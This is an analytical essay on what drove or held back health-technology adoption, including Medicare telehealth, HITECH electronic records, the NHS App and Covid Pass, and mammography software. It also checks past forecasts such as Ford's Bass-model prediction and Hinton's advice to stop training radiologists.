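Telehealth made up 0.1% of primary care visits in traditional Medicare in February 2020 and 43.5% in April. Weekly telehealth visits rose from about 2,000 to 1.28 million. The share also rose because in-person care fell sharply. ASPE's figures imply that primary care visits of all kinds fell from about 4.7 million a week to 2.9 million. If the total had held steady, 1.28 million telehealth visits would have made up about 27% of it.

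*Updated Medicare FFS Telehealth Trends by Beneficiary Characteristics, Visit Specialty, and State* (Samson, Couture and colleagues, 2023) reports that traditional Medicare paid for 860,807 telehealth visits in 2019, 53.1 million in 2020 and 37.0 million in 2021. Even in 2020, telehealth made up only 5.3% of all visits, but Samson and colleagues count almost anything a clinician bills for as a visit, including scans and laboratory work.

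Medicare's payment rules were probably not the only obstacle to telehealth before the pandemic. Even in rural areas, where the old rules allowed it, telehealth made up only 0.2% of visits in 2019. Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, had considerable freedom to cover telehealth before the pandemic, yet it accounted for less than 1% of their members' visits. Use then rose about as steeply as in traditional Medicare. Samson and colleagues think earlier use was likely low because the plans mostly hired national telehealth companies, which let members see an unfamiliar doctor by video but not their own.

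That doctor's reluctance may have come from Medicare's rules. A practice has little reason to set up video visits if one of its largest payers won't pay for them, so the limits in traditional Medicare could also have kept telehealth from patients in other plans. Medicare Advantage is therefore a poor control group for 2020.

The need for telehealth rose in the same month that the payment rules changed, because patients feared infection and many clinics stopped seeing people in person. Comparing cities can help show the effect of need, since they had the same federal rules but very different outbreaks. In April 2020, telehealth's share of Medicare primary care visits ranged from 37.8% in Phoenix to 73.1% in Boston. Detroit and San Francisco were both at about 60%, although Detroit had sixteen times as many COVID-19 hospitalizations per Medicare patient. Across the 15 large cities that ASPE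 lists, the correlation between hospitalizations and telehealth is about 0.4, so the severity of the outbreak accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation. ASPE suggests that some patients and doctors were more prepared to use telehealth than others. But hospitalizations are an imperfect measure of need, because San Francisco told people to stay at home before it had many cases.

### Use after the need receded

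The following years are more informative, because the need for telehealth fell while Medicare kept paying for it. CMS, which runs Medicare, published the figures in its *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026). Among patients who had any service that telehealth could have provided, the share who had at least one telehealth service in the year fell from 48% in 2020 to 34% in 2021, 29% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 2024, and 23% in 2025.

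Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues (2026), in *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized*, analyzed 411 million primary care visits by patients of all ages. Telehealth's share was just over 8% in July 2022, leveled off at 6–7% from mid-2023, and was just under 6% in October 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 43.5% share in April 2020, which covers only traditional Medicare, but no plausible difference between the two groups of patients would explain so large a fall.

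Once patients and doctors could safely meet in person, they mostly did, and telehealth use fell well below its 2020 level. Payment had therefore not been the only obstacle. But use remained far above its 2019 level. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports 11.1 million telehealth visits in traditional Medicare in the first half of 2025, about thirteen times the total for all of 2019, though the two counts use somewhat different definitions.

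How widely doctors seem to have adopted telehealth depends heavily on the level at which uptake is measured. The first three rows of the table come from American Medical Association surveys of physicians, reported in Kane's *Patient-Facing Telehealth*.

| Measure | Before the pandemic | 2020 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians whose practice uses telehealth | 25.1% (2018) | 79.0% | 71.4% (2024) |
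| Physicians who held a video visit in the past week | – | 59.1% | 49.6% (2024) |
| Physicians who held over a fifth of that week's visits by video | – | 16.1% | 9.3% (2024) |
| Eligible traditional Medicare patients with any telehealth service that year | – | 48% | 23% (2025) |
| Primary care visits by telehealth | 0.1% (February 2020, traditional Medicare) | 43.5% (April, traditional Medicare) | Just under 6% (October 2025, all patients) |

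The headline figures of 71.4% and 6% can therefore both be right. The higher figure means that someone in the practice uses some form of telehealth, including phone calls and remote monitoring. It is a good measure of how many practices could already hold video visits, but it is a poor guide to how many visits they will hold by video.

Among physicians whose specialty allowed remote visits but whose practices held none, 60.0% told Kane that the doctors preferred to see patients in person. Only 25.0% mentioned inadequate payment, 20.5% a lack of interest from patients, and 13.4% the cost of setting up remote visits. These answers date from 2024, when Medicare was paying for remote visits, so they don't show why doctors held back before 2020. They also come from the minority who still weren't using remote visits after a pandemic, a group bound to include the most reluctant doctors.

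Some of that preference reflects the type of work rather than habit. In 2024, 56.9% of psychiatrists held more than a fifth of their visits by video, compared with 2.9% of surgeons. Samson and colleagues found that mental health specialists still held 35% of their visits by telehealth at the end of 2021, while the share for other specialists had fallen from 10% in April 2020 to 1%. Psychiatry had also dominated rural telemedicine before the pandemic, so the waivers did not greatly change which kinds of care suit video.

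For two decades, Medicare covered telehealth mainly in rural areas, where people live far from doctors. This reflected an assumption that rural patients would want it most, but once Medicare paid for everyone, city patients used it more. Telehealth accounted for 3.8% of their visits in 2021, compared with 2.7% in rural areas. In later data from Bartelt and colleagues, metropolitan patients used telehealth at about twice the rate of patients in small towns and the countryside.

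### The lapse in coverage in October 2025

Congress repeatedly extended the expanded Medicare telehealth coverage but never made it permanent. The latest extension had just run out when the government shut down on October 1, 2025. The lapse lasted until November 13, according to *Medicare Telehealth Impact Statements January 2026* (2026), from the Alliance for Connected Care, which lobbies for telehealth. For those six weeks, payment was uncertain, but the equipment, the patients' needs and everyone's habits did not change.

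Mehrotra and colleagues used records from health systems across the country to compare October 1–17 with the previous three months. Telehealth's share of office visits fell by 24% among patients in traditional Medicare and by 13% among those in Medicare Advantage. These are relative falls in a share, although news reports such as PYMNTS's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities Extended, but Another Policy Cliff Looms* (2025) described them as falls in the number of visits. Telehealth had been about 5% of Medicare outpatient visits, so a 24% fall would take it to roughly 3.8%.

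Privately run plans could keep covering telehealth during the lapse, so their members can serve as a comparison group. If the 13% fall among them had a cause that affected everyone, such as the season, subtracting it from the 24% fall leaves 11 points due to the lapse. Dividing instead of subtracting gives a similar estimate of 13% (0.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.87).

But clinics may have cut telehealth for both groups because of the lapse. *Physicians Face Medicare Telehealth Woes Amid Federal Government Shutdown*, from The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, quotes a website notice from NYU Langone, a large New York health system, saying that Medicare and Medicaid patients could not book new video visits. Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, has its own telehealth rules, so at least one provider restricted more patients than the law required. If others did the same with Medicare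 Advantage patients, some or all of the 13% was also due to the lapse. The effect on traditional Medicare is then between 11% and 24%, provided that nothing else changed the share for those patients alone.

Even the top of that range probably understates what a permanent loss of payment would do:

- Medicare's old limits on location did not return for mental health care, one of the main uses of telehealth. AAPP's *Telehealth During the Federal Shutdown* (2025), a notice to psychiatric pharmacists, quotes the Medicare bulletin on this point.
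- Most people expected Congress to restore the coverage. Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities Have Expired* (2025), a law firm's alert, explains that Medicare told its contractors to hold claims instead of rejecting them, so a clinic could keep working and hope to collect later.
- Clinics that kept going were right to hope. APMA, the podiatrists' association, reports that the law ending the shutdown also paid for the visits held during it.

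The lapse thus tested the effect of a few weeks' doubt about payment, and organizations responded very differently. Sanford, another health system, kept offering the visits without knowing whether it would be paid, while NYU Langone stopped new bookings. In several states, including New York, Florida and Washington, telehealth use fell by nearly 40% or more, although the federal rule was the same everywhere. A decision by one or two large health systems could produce such a difference between states, even if no patient or doctor changed their mind about video.

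Medicare telehealth coverage lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026. On February 3, President Trump signed an extension to December 31, 2027 (McGuireWoods, *Understanding Congress' Latest Extension of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*, 2026). Anyone forecasting American telehealth for 2028 therefore also has to predict whether Congress will extend coverage again.

### Paying hospitals to install electronic records

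The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) of 2009 comes closer to a proper experiment because it paid acute care hospitals to adopt electronic records but excluded other kinds, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared the two groups from 2008 to 2015. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) summarizes their findings.

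| Hospitals | Adoption per year before the payments | Adoption per year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible (4,268) | 3.2% | 14.2% | +11.0 points |
| Ineligible (851) | 0.1% | 3.3% | +3.2 points |

Adoption sped up by 7.8 points a year more at eligible hospitals than at ineligible ones, which is the estimated effect of the payments. This estimate assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without the payments, which is doubtful because eligible hospitals were already adopting records and the others had hardly begun. If eligible hospitals would have sped up by twice as much as the others anyway, or 6.4 points, the payments would still account for 4.6 of their 11.0 points. The estimate could also be too low, since a bigger market for record systems may have made it easier for ineligible hospitals to buy one.

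Over five years, the extra 7.8 percentage points a year add up to 39% of eligible hospitals, or nearly 1,700. The government paid hospitals about $21 billion, or roughly $13 million for each one that would not otherwise have adopted electronic records by then. Many of these would surely have adopted them later, so the money mostly sped up adoption. Adler-Milstein thought the spending might not feel worthwhile in 2017 but would in another decade.

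Hospitals made less progress in using electronic health records than in adopting them. *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* (Anzalone, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an annual survey that about half of American hospitals answer. The share with a comprehensive system rose from 2% in 2008 to 75% in 2020, and by 2023 nearly all had software that met the federal standard. But rural hospitals fell as much as 25 percentage points behind urban ones in adopting records, and in 2021–2023 they were still 4 to 15 points behind in more advanced uses, such as exchanging records with other providers. The payment rules rewarded hospitals for completing listed tasks, such as adopting secure email and tracking the number of messages. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* cites critics who described the result as a "check the box" program.

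HITECH also affected the technologies followed here. Hospitals installed the record systems Congress paid for, and because patient portals and most medication alerts come with those systems, this removed a real obstacle to both. Yet the share of adults who looked at their records online rose by only about two percentage points a year from 2014 to 2020, and doctors kept dismissing most of the alerts. The program also paid office-based providers $16.2 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals*. It paid them for carrying out the same kind of listed tasks and did not require that patients' health improve.

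### The NHS App and the Covid Pass

England tried online records again in January 2019, when it launched the NHS App. Unlike HealthSpace's basic account, the app connected to the family doctor's system, so patients could read their record and order repeat prescriptions. Registration was also laborious, and use grew slowly at first.

On May 17, 2021 the government added the Covid Pass to the NHS App, letting people prove their vaccination status for travel and later for some events. KC, Tewolde and colleagues (2023), in *Uptake and adoption of the NHS App in England*, found 2.35 million registrations from the app's launch to the end of April 2021, and another 2.10 million in May. By January 2022 the app had 22 million users, of whom more than 18 million had joined since the Pass was added, according to Computer Weekly's *NHS App exceeds 22 million user mark*. Those figures imply that the app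 had closer to 4 million users than 2.35 million before the Pass, and it isn't clear why the two sources differ. On either count, at least four in five users had joined since the Pass was added.

The pandemic had increased use before then. KC and colleagues extended the trend from before the first lockdown and estimate that, leaving out the month of the Pass, log-ins a year after the lockdown were about three times the projected number. This multiple is rough because the trend is based on little more than a year of data from a new app.

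Most of the new users had signed up to get the Pass. *Differences in Use of a Patient Portal Across Sociodemographic Groups* (KC, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2024) reports 448 million log-ins between March 2020 and June 2022 but only 21.3 million prescription orders, or one for every 21 log-ins. *Qualitative evaluation of the implementation and national roll-out of the NHS App* (Reidy, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with patients and staff from 2021 to 2023. Many of the patients had heard of the app only because of the Pass, and some did not know what they would use the app for once they no longer had to show a Pass.

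Use of the NHS App had fallen by early 2023. Practice Index's *Use of NHS App falling* (2023), citing the Health Service Journal, reports that 5.9 million people looked at their record in March 2023, down from 6.6 million a year earlier. The charity Patient Safety Learning (2023), also citing the journal, adds that patients booked or cancelled 28% fewer appointments through the app than in October 2022. Much of this was outside patients' control, because each practice decides whether to allow online booking, and many had switched it off during the pandemic so that staff could direct people to the right clinician.

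A forecaster who predicted at that point that the app would remain little used would have been badly wrong. The last two columns come from NHS England's *NHS App reaches record users on fifth anniversary* (2023) and *NHS App Management Information* (2026).

| | May 2021 | November 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations to date | 4.4 million | 33.6 million | 42.2 million |
| Log-ins that month | 16.7 million | 25.8 million | 80.0 million |
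| Repeat prescriptions ordered that month | At most 0.5 million | 3.2 million | 7.6 million |

Between the last two dates, registrations grew by a quarter while log-ins tripled. In July 2026, 15.4 million people used the app, which is 37% of registrations, and 6.1 million of them ordered a prescription. Over the previous twelve months 28.3 million people had used it, so about a third of those registered had not. ICT&health's *NHS App reaches 16.7 million monthly users in England* (2026) reports that the number of monthly users rose 24% in the year to September.

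The Pass clearly got people to register, the step at which most people who had downloaded the HealthSpace form gave up. It is harder to judge whether the Pass also caused the regular use that came later. NHS England kept adding reasons to open the app, and *The NHS App after the pandemic* (Day, 2023) lists several from that period, including hospital appointments and messages from the practice. Americans also started using their portals more between 2020 and 2022, without needing them as a vaccine passport. Useful services would most likely have produced the same growth without the Pass, but some years later.

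KC and colleagues found that registration rates were 34% lower at practices in the most deprived areas than at those in the least deprived, even though everyone needed the same Pass to travel.

### A payment that bought no accuracy and a mandate nobody enforced

Two American programs in medical imaging suggest that a new payment or legal requirement is not enough to predict success, despite the example of HITECH.

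Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist reads the image, then checks the marks before deciding whether to call the woman back. American regulators approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare raised its payment for mammograms read with the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three quarters of screening mammograms in Medicare. The higher payment probably contributed to this growth, given the timing, but its effect can't be measured without a comparison group that didn't receive it.

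*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Constance Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms radiologists read with detection software between 2003 and 2009 and 130,000 they read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of the cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with it and 91.4% without it. In both groups, they detected about four cancers per 1,000 screenings. The study was not randomized, so clinics that bought the software may have differed in other ways. But radiologists who had worked both ways missed a larger share of cancers with the software than without it.

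By most levels of uptake, this was the most successful decision support ever sold in the United States. Clinics bought it and radiologists used it every day for years, but it did not reach the last level, better health.

The mandate for decision support in imaging failed much earlier. The Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014 required doctors to consult approved software about whether a scan was appropriate before ordering a CT, an MRI or another advanced scan for a Medicare patient. Medicare would pay for the scan only if the claim showed that the doctor had consulted the software, though the doctor could ignore its advice.

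The rule was due to take effect in 2017. Medicare postponed it more than once, then in 2020 began a trial period without penalties, which it later extended. It had found no workable way to check each consultation against the separate claim from whoever performed the scan, and it feared mistakenly refusing to pay for legitimate scans. It withdrew the regulations from the start of 2024, having never refused a claim under them. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether compulsory advice would have changed what doctors order, but it does show that a legal deadline can be a poor predictor of what clinics will be doing on that date.

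### Payment, rules, need or habit

| Change | What changed | Obstacle it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Telehealth waivers, March 2020 | Payment, rules and need, all at once | Some mix of the three |
| End of the emergency, 2021–2025 | Need fell while Medicare kept paying | Need, for most visits |
| Lapse in coverage, October 2025 | Certainty of payment | Payment, for perhaps 11–24% of telehealth's share in the short run |
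| HITECH, 2009 | Payment to hospitals | Payment, for installing records |
| Covid Pass, May 2021 | A pressing reason to register | Need, for registering |
| Payment for computer-aided mammography, 2002 | Payment to clinics | Probably payment, for routine use but not for accuracy |

Payment increased use most where an organization had to make one large decision. A hospital buys a record system once, and its staff then have little choice but to use it. Payment makes video calls possible, but doctors and patients still choose between a call and an in-person visit at every appointment. Mammography software is closer to the record system, since its marks appear on the screen whether or not the radiologist wants them.

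Habit is the hardest of the four to identify, because there is no date on which it changed. The best evidence for it is use that continues after the need has gone. Telehealth use settled at many times its level before 2020, and part of that must come from people who tried video in the pandemic and liked it. But Medicare was still paying and clinics still had the equipment, so it is impossible to say how large that part is. The NHS App provides slightly better evidence. Millions of people still had it on their phones when they no longer needed the Pass, and for about a year they used it less. They came back when it could save them a trip or a phone call, which suggests that having used a tool before creates less of a habit than having a regular task to do with it.

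## Old forecasts checked against what happened

Few people in the 2010s could have foreseen the pandemic, the Medicare waivers or the Covid Pass, so what happened from 2020 on is a hard test of earlier forecasts. Forecasters also often leave out details needed to check their forecasts later, such as what counts as use. One exception is a forecast of personal health records whose data, equation and coefficients were all published.

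### Personal health records by 2020

In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Ford and colleagues predicted that more than 75% of Americans would use personal health records by 2020. They used the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of new consumer goods. In this model, people adopt a product either independently, perhaps because of an advertisement, or because others already have it. If F is the share of people who have adopted so far, the chance that any remaining person adopts in the next year is about p + qF. The coefficient p is the rate of independent adoption and q is the strength of imitation. After t years, the share who have adopted is:

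F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

When q is much larger than p, adoption starts slowly, speeds up as imitators join in, and slows again when few people are left to adopt. When q is smaller than p, adoption is fastest at the start.

The team used HINTS to count people who, in the past year, had both kept track of health information online and contacted a doctor's office online. Their share was 5.16% in 2008, 9.80% in 2011 and 17.17% in 2013. Experts disagreed about when these records first came out, so the team fitted p and q to the three data points separately for each of three starting years. With 2001 as the starting year, the best fit was q = 0.268 and q/p = 117.04, so p was about 0.0023. At these values, about 0.2% of people would adopt in the first year, but once half the population had a record, nearly 14% of the rest would adopt each year.

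In the table below, the percentages for 2020 onward are a new calculation from the published coefficients, not figures that Ford and colleagues printed.

| | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass curve, 2001 start | 4.6% | 10.6% | 17.3% | 59% | 71% | 81% |
| Bass curve, 2004 start | 4.4% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 52% | 63% | 73% |
| Bass curve, 2007 start | 4.0% | 11.0% | 16.4% | 39% | 45% | 52% |
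| Survey: used both functions | 5.2% | 9.8% | 17.2% | – | – | – |
| Survey: looked at a portal | – | – | – | 38% | 57% | 65% |

The recalculated curves match the published fits for 2008 to 2013 to within about 0.1 points, so the formula and coefficients seem right. (The 2007 curve matches only if 2007 counts as year one.) But none of the curves comes near 75% in 2020. The 2001 curve gives 59% for that year and does not pass 75% until 2023. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, and counting 2001 as year one would raise the 2020 figure only to 65%.

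The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract, predicting that "a plurality" of Americans will use the records by 2020 if the starting year is 2001 or 2004. It calls the 2001 curve the closest fit in one place and the 2004 curve the best-performing model in another. The headline forecast was at least 16 percentage points too high by the paper's own equation.

Compared with measured portal access, the headline forecast was 37 points too high in 2020. The 2001 curve was 21 points too high in 2020 and 16 points too high in 2024. The 2007 curve fit the early data worst but was within a point of the measured figure in 2020 and 13 points too low in 2024, so a close fit to the early data was a poor guide to which curve would do best.

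These errors are approximate because the forecast and the outcome measure different things. ASTP/ONC counts anyone who was offered a portal and looked at it at least once in the year, whereas Ford and colleagues required two kinds of activity. The portal measure is probably more generous, which would make the forecast even further off. But the early survey questions did not mention health records by name, so someone without a portal who kept notes in an online file and emailed the clinic would have counted. Requiring both activities also made a large difference, since 17% of adults did both in 2013 but 41% did at least one.

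### Why three early points cannot fix a ceiling

F(t) rises toward 100%, which means that everyone eventually adopts. A forecaster who doubts this can multiply F(t) by a ceiling, the largest share of people who will ever adopt. Ford and colleagues' data can't show what that ceiling should be. The next table, also a new calculation, shows results for three ceilings with the same 2001 start. The lower two use values of p and q chosen to fit the same survey points (p = 0.0038 and q = 0.313 for a 50% ceiling, p = 0.0042 and q = 0.401 for 30%).

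| Assumed ceiling | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6% | 10.6% | 17.3% | 59% | 81% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 42% | 47% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 11.1% | 17.1% | 29% | 30% |

All three curves stay within two percentage points of every survey result, which appears to be the tolerance Ford and colleagues set. The curve with a 50% ceiling fits almost as well as the one with a 100% ceiling. But the curves' forecasts for 2024 range from 30% to 81%.

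This is because a ceiling affects the curve mainly by slowing growth, and growth had not slowed by 2013. On the 2001 curve with no lower ceiling, growth would keep accelerating until 2018. Before that point, a small market filling quickly looks much like a large one filling slowly.

Ford and colleagues tested how stable their forecast was by refitting the 2004 model without the 2013 data. The estimate for 2020 moved by less than a point. This is reassuring about p and q, but the ceiling was 100% in both fits, so the test could not detect an error in the ceiling.

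Portal use grew slowly in the years before 2020, when the 2001 curve should have been steepest, and jumped only afterwards, so it did not follow a smooth S-curve.

### Forecasts of records that were too low

Ford and colleagues also compared their forecast with official targets. To earn federal payments for electronic records, a provider needed 5% of its patients to communicate with it electronically by 2014, and the proposed target for 2017 was 10%. The team turned these targets into a Bass curve, which gives about 18% use in 2020 and 34% in 2024. Measured access was about twice as high in both years. The targets were minimum requirements, not predictions, but Ford and colleagues were right that officials could have set them higher.

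They also suggested that the program might be slowing innovation, because the curve for the targets had a low p. That argument is circular, because a curve drawn through targets describes only the targets and can't show how the program affected patients.

In 2016, a MedCity News writer dismissed the 75% forecast as wishful thinking and called the paper's mention of a "burgeoning market" for personal health records "hilarious." The writer had spent years asking for evidence that anyone used standalone records. The skepticism was justified about the forecast and standalone records, but not about the market as a whole, because portals became common.

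A later forecast may also prove too low. In *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), again including Ford and Huerta, applied a version of the Bass model to hospital data from 2006 to 2014. They used an industry scale that runs from Stage 0, where a hospital lacks at least one basic departmental system, to Stage 7, where it has given up paper charts and can share records with everyone entitled to them. They predicted that the number of hospitals at Stage 5 would peak in 2019 and the number at Stage 6 in 2026, and that most hospitals would not reach Stage 7 until 2035.

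It is too early to score the last of these predictions, and the usual figures on hospital records use a different scale. A table in the paper also gives 2027 as the midpoint year for Stage 7, which is hard to reconcile with the text. But there is reason to expect the prediction to be too low. Hardly any hospitals had reached Stages 6 and 7 by 2014, and the fitted imitation coefficients (q) for those stages were almost zero. When q is zero, adoption rises fastest at the start and never accelerates in the basic Bass model. If hospitals start copying one another once enough of them have dropped paper, a model fitted this early will miss it.

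Kharrazi and colleagues made their forecast conditional on no major change in policy and no leap in technology, such as effective AI. Progress in AI since 2018 has made that condition doubtful. If AI brings hospitals to Stage 7 well before 2035, the forecast date will have been wrong for a reason that Kharrazi and colleagues had named.

### Telehealth after the spring of 2020

In May 2020, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that up to $250 billion of annual American health spending could become virtual. This was about a fifth of what Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers spent on office, outpatient and home care. By late 2025, telehealth made up just under 6% of primary care visits. The comparison is loose because McKinsey was describing what was possible, set no date and counted dollars instead of visits. Even so, its figure would have been far too high as a forecast of ordinary care.

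A forecast that ignored the pandemic and extended the earlier trend would have been wrong in the other direction, too low. The share of rural Medicare patients using telemedicine grew by about 18% a year to reach 0.9% in 2019. Another six years at that rate would have brought it to 2.4% in 2025, but 23% of eligible patients in traditional Medicare used telehealth that year. The 23% includes city patients, who use telehealth more, but this can't account for most of a ninefold gap.

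Both methods failed because their data came from unusual conditions. Clinics were closed during the period covered by the spring 2020 figures, and before 2020 payment rules kept most patients from using video visits. A better forecast in 2020 would have started with the kinds of care that suited video before the pandemic and then considered which rules would last.

### Computers that diagnose

Doctors and engineers have been predicting computer diagnosis since at least 1962, when the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin imagined a visit in 2012 to a family doctor who had a central diagnostic computer and each patient's lifelong electronic record. Ackerman (2000), in *Electronics and Health Care Revisited*, checked his forecast and found that much of the equipment was becoming real, including new ways for surgeons to see inside the body. Zworykin had not predicted surgical robots, which by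 2000 were drilling bone for replacement joints and steadying surgeons' hands during heart operations.

Zworykin had also left out what Ackerman called the politics of health care. The diagnostic computer was supposed to give doctors more time for the whole patient, but in 2000 most doctors barely had time to make a considered diagnosis. Even so, a 50-year forecast of electronic records was fairly accurate. Kharrazi and colleagues report that the share of nonfederal American hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, so the forecast's target year, 2012, fell in the middle of the change. The forecast of a lifelong record was less accurate, since few adults had combined their records even by 2024.

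The best-known early forecast came from William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University. In *Medicine and the Computer*, Schwartz (1970) expected that by 2000 computers would have their main effect by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician." He also warned of psychological, organizational, legal and economic obstacles to their use.

Seventeen years later, Schwartz reviewed the forecast with two computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, conceded that few programs, if any, were advising doctors in practice. They mostly blamed the programs:

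- Programs built from if-then rules, like MYCIN, became unreliable as they grew, because a new rule could interfere with old ones in ways that were hard to predict. Companies used such programs successfully to find faults in telephone lines, where a missed fault does less harm than a missed diagnosis.
- Programs that compared patients with stored disease profiles, like INTERNIST, could not follow an illness as it developed or allow for one disease changing the signs of another.
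- Newer programs reasoned about causes. If a patient had lost too little blood to explain their anemia, the program would look for another cause. But when such a program examined every case in full detail, it was too slow to be practical, even on the fast computers of the time.

They then forecast, more carefully, that it was still possible that a range of programs would be able to "greatly assist the physician" by 2000, but highly unlikely that this would happen much earlier. They were right that it would not happen much earlier. The forecast for 2000 is harder to score, because a forecast that something is possible can hardly be wrong.

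By 2000, doctors could get several diagnostic programs, including QMR and Iliad, but the programs were confined to the role of assistants. The main reason was probably still their limited capability, since QMR and Iliad improved doctors' diagnoses of hard cases only modestly in the 1999 trial. Ackerman instead attributed this to the politics of the profession, since only a physician may make a diagnosis.

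Schwartz's 1970 forecast looks better today. He may have predicted the right outcome about 25 years too early. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of physicians reported using AI in their work, and nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. Many retellings omit the words "It might be 10 years," which appear in the longer quotation in The New Republic.

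The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and patients would respond, which was outside his field.

The prediction about image reading was partly right. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes a program from 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released hundreds more programs, but most look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Their accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the test data.

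General-purpose AI models, which can attempt any image, have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 difficult cases. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and trainees 45%, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for the newer model. Hinton's five-year date was clearly too early for cases like these. The ten-year date is harder to judge, because those scores are a year old and stronger models have since been released. Models also need to indicate when their answers are uncertain, and The Decoder reports that many gave wrong answers with full confidence on a later version of the test.

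AI has come closest to fulfilling the prediction in breast screening, where the older detection software failed. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which an AI system read the mammograms first. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and the screening found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms. The older software's failure was therefore a poor guide to what AI could do.

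The advice to stop training radiologists looks much worse. *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* (AuntMinnie) reports that the United States had 34,328 practicing radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. Annual residency positions, where new radiologists train, rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. The American College of Radiology gives a 17.3% rise in radiologists from 2014 to 2023, while an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the increase at about 10% in ten years. The counts differ, but none shows a fall. In late November 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reported that radiologists were still in demand.

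Some of this demand has little to do with AI. The number of radiologists per 100,000 people hardly changed between 2010 and 2022, and the share leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

If radiology programs had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting people in 2016, the first missing class would have finished around 2021, because training takes five or six years. By 2026 the country would have been short of about five classes, or roughly 6,000 radiologists, a sixth of the present workforce.

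### Why the jobs survived

A popular explanation is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Mousa also argues that faster reading creates more demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, reports came back in about half the time, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

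These arguments are sound but not sufficient. If AI had taken over all the reading and the other tasks had grown in line with the number of scans, radiologists would need 64% as much time per scan. With 25% more scans, the total workload would be 80% of what it was, and one radiologist in five would have been surplus. The 36% of time spent reading may also be too low a figure for today's radiologists, many of whom read scans remotely and do little else. The more important reason must be that AI has not taken over the reading.

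AI has not replaced radiologists partly because its abilities are limited and partly because of payment and liability. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. According to Mousa, many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses made by software alone, and American regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this, but Katz's view is still evidence that some employers would move quickly if the rules changed.

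Around half of American radiologists now use AI in some way, though that figure is closer to the share who have tried it than the share who use it regularly. The software also does not necessarily save them time. Stanford's Curtis Langlotz points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its findings are real.

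AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton had meant only image analysis and now thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. That is a reasonable defense of his prediction, but not of his advice, which depended on the timing.

Gans and his co-authors made a better forecast in their book *Prediction Machines* by listing what radiologists do. They concluded that people would keep five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and deciding when to override the machine. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles.

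### Errors about capability and errors about use

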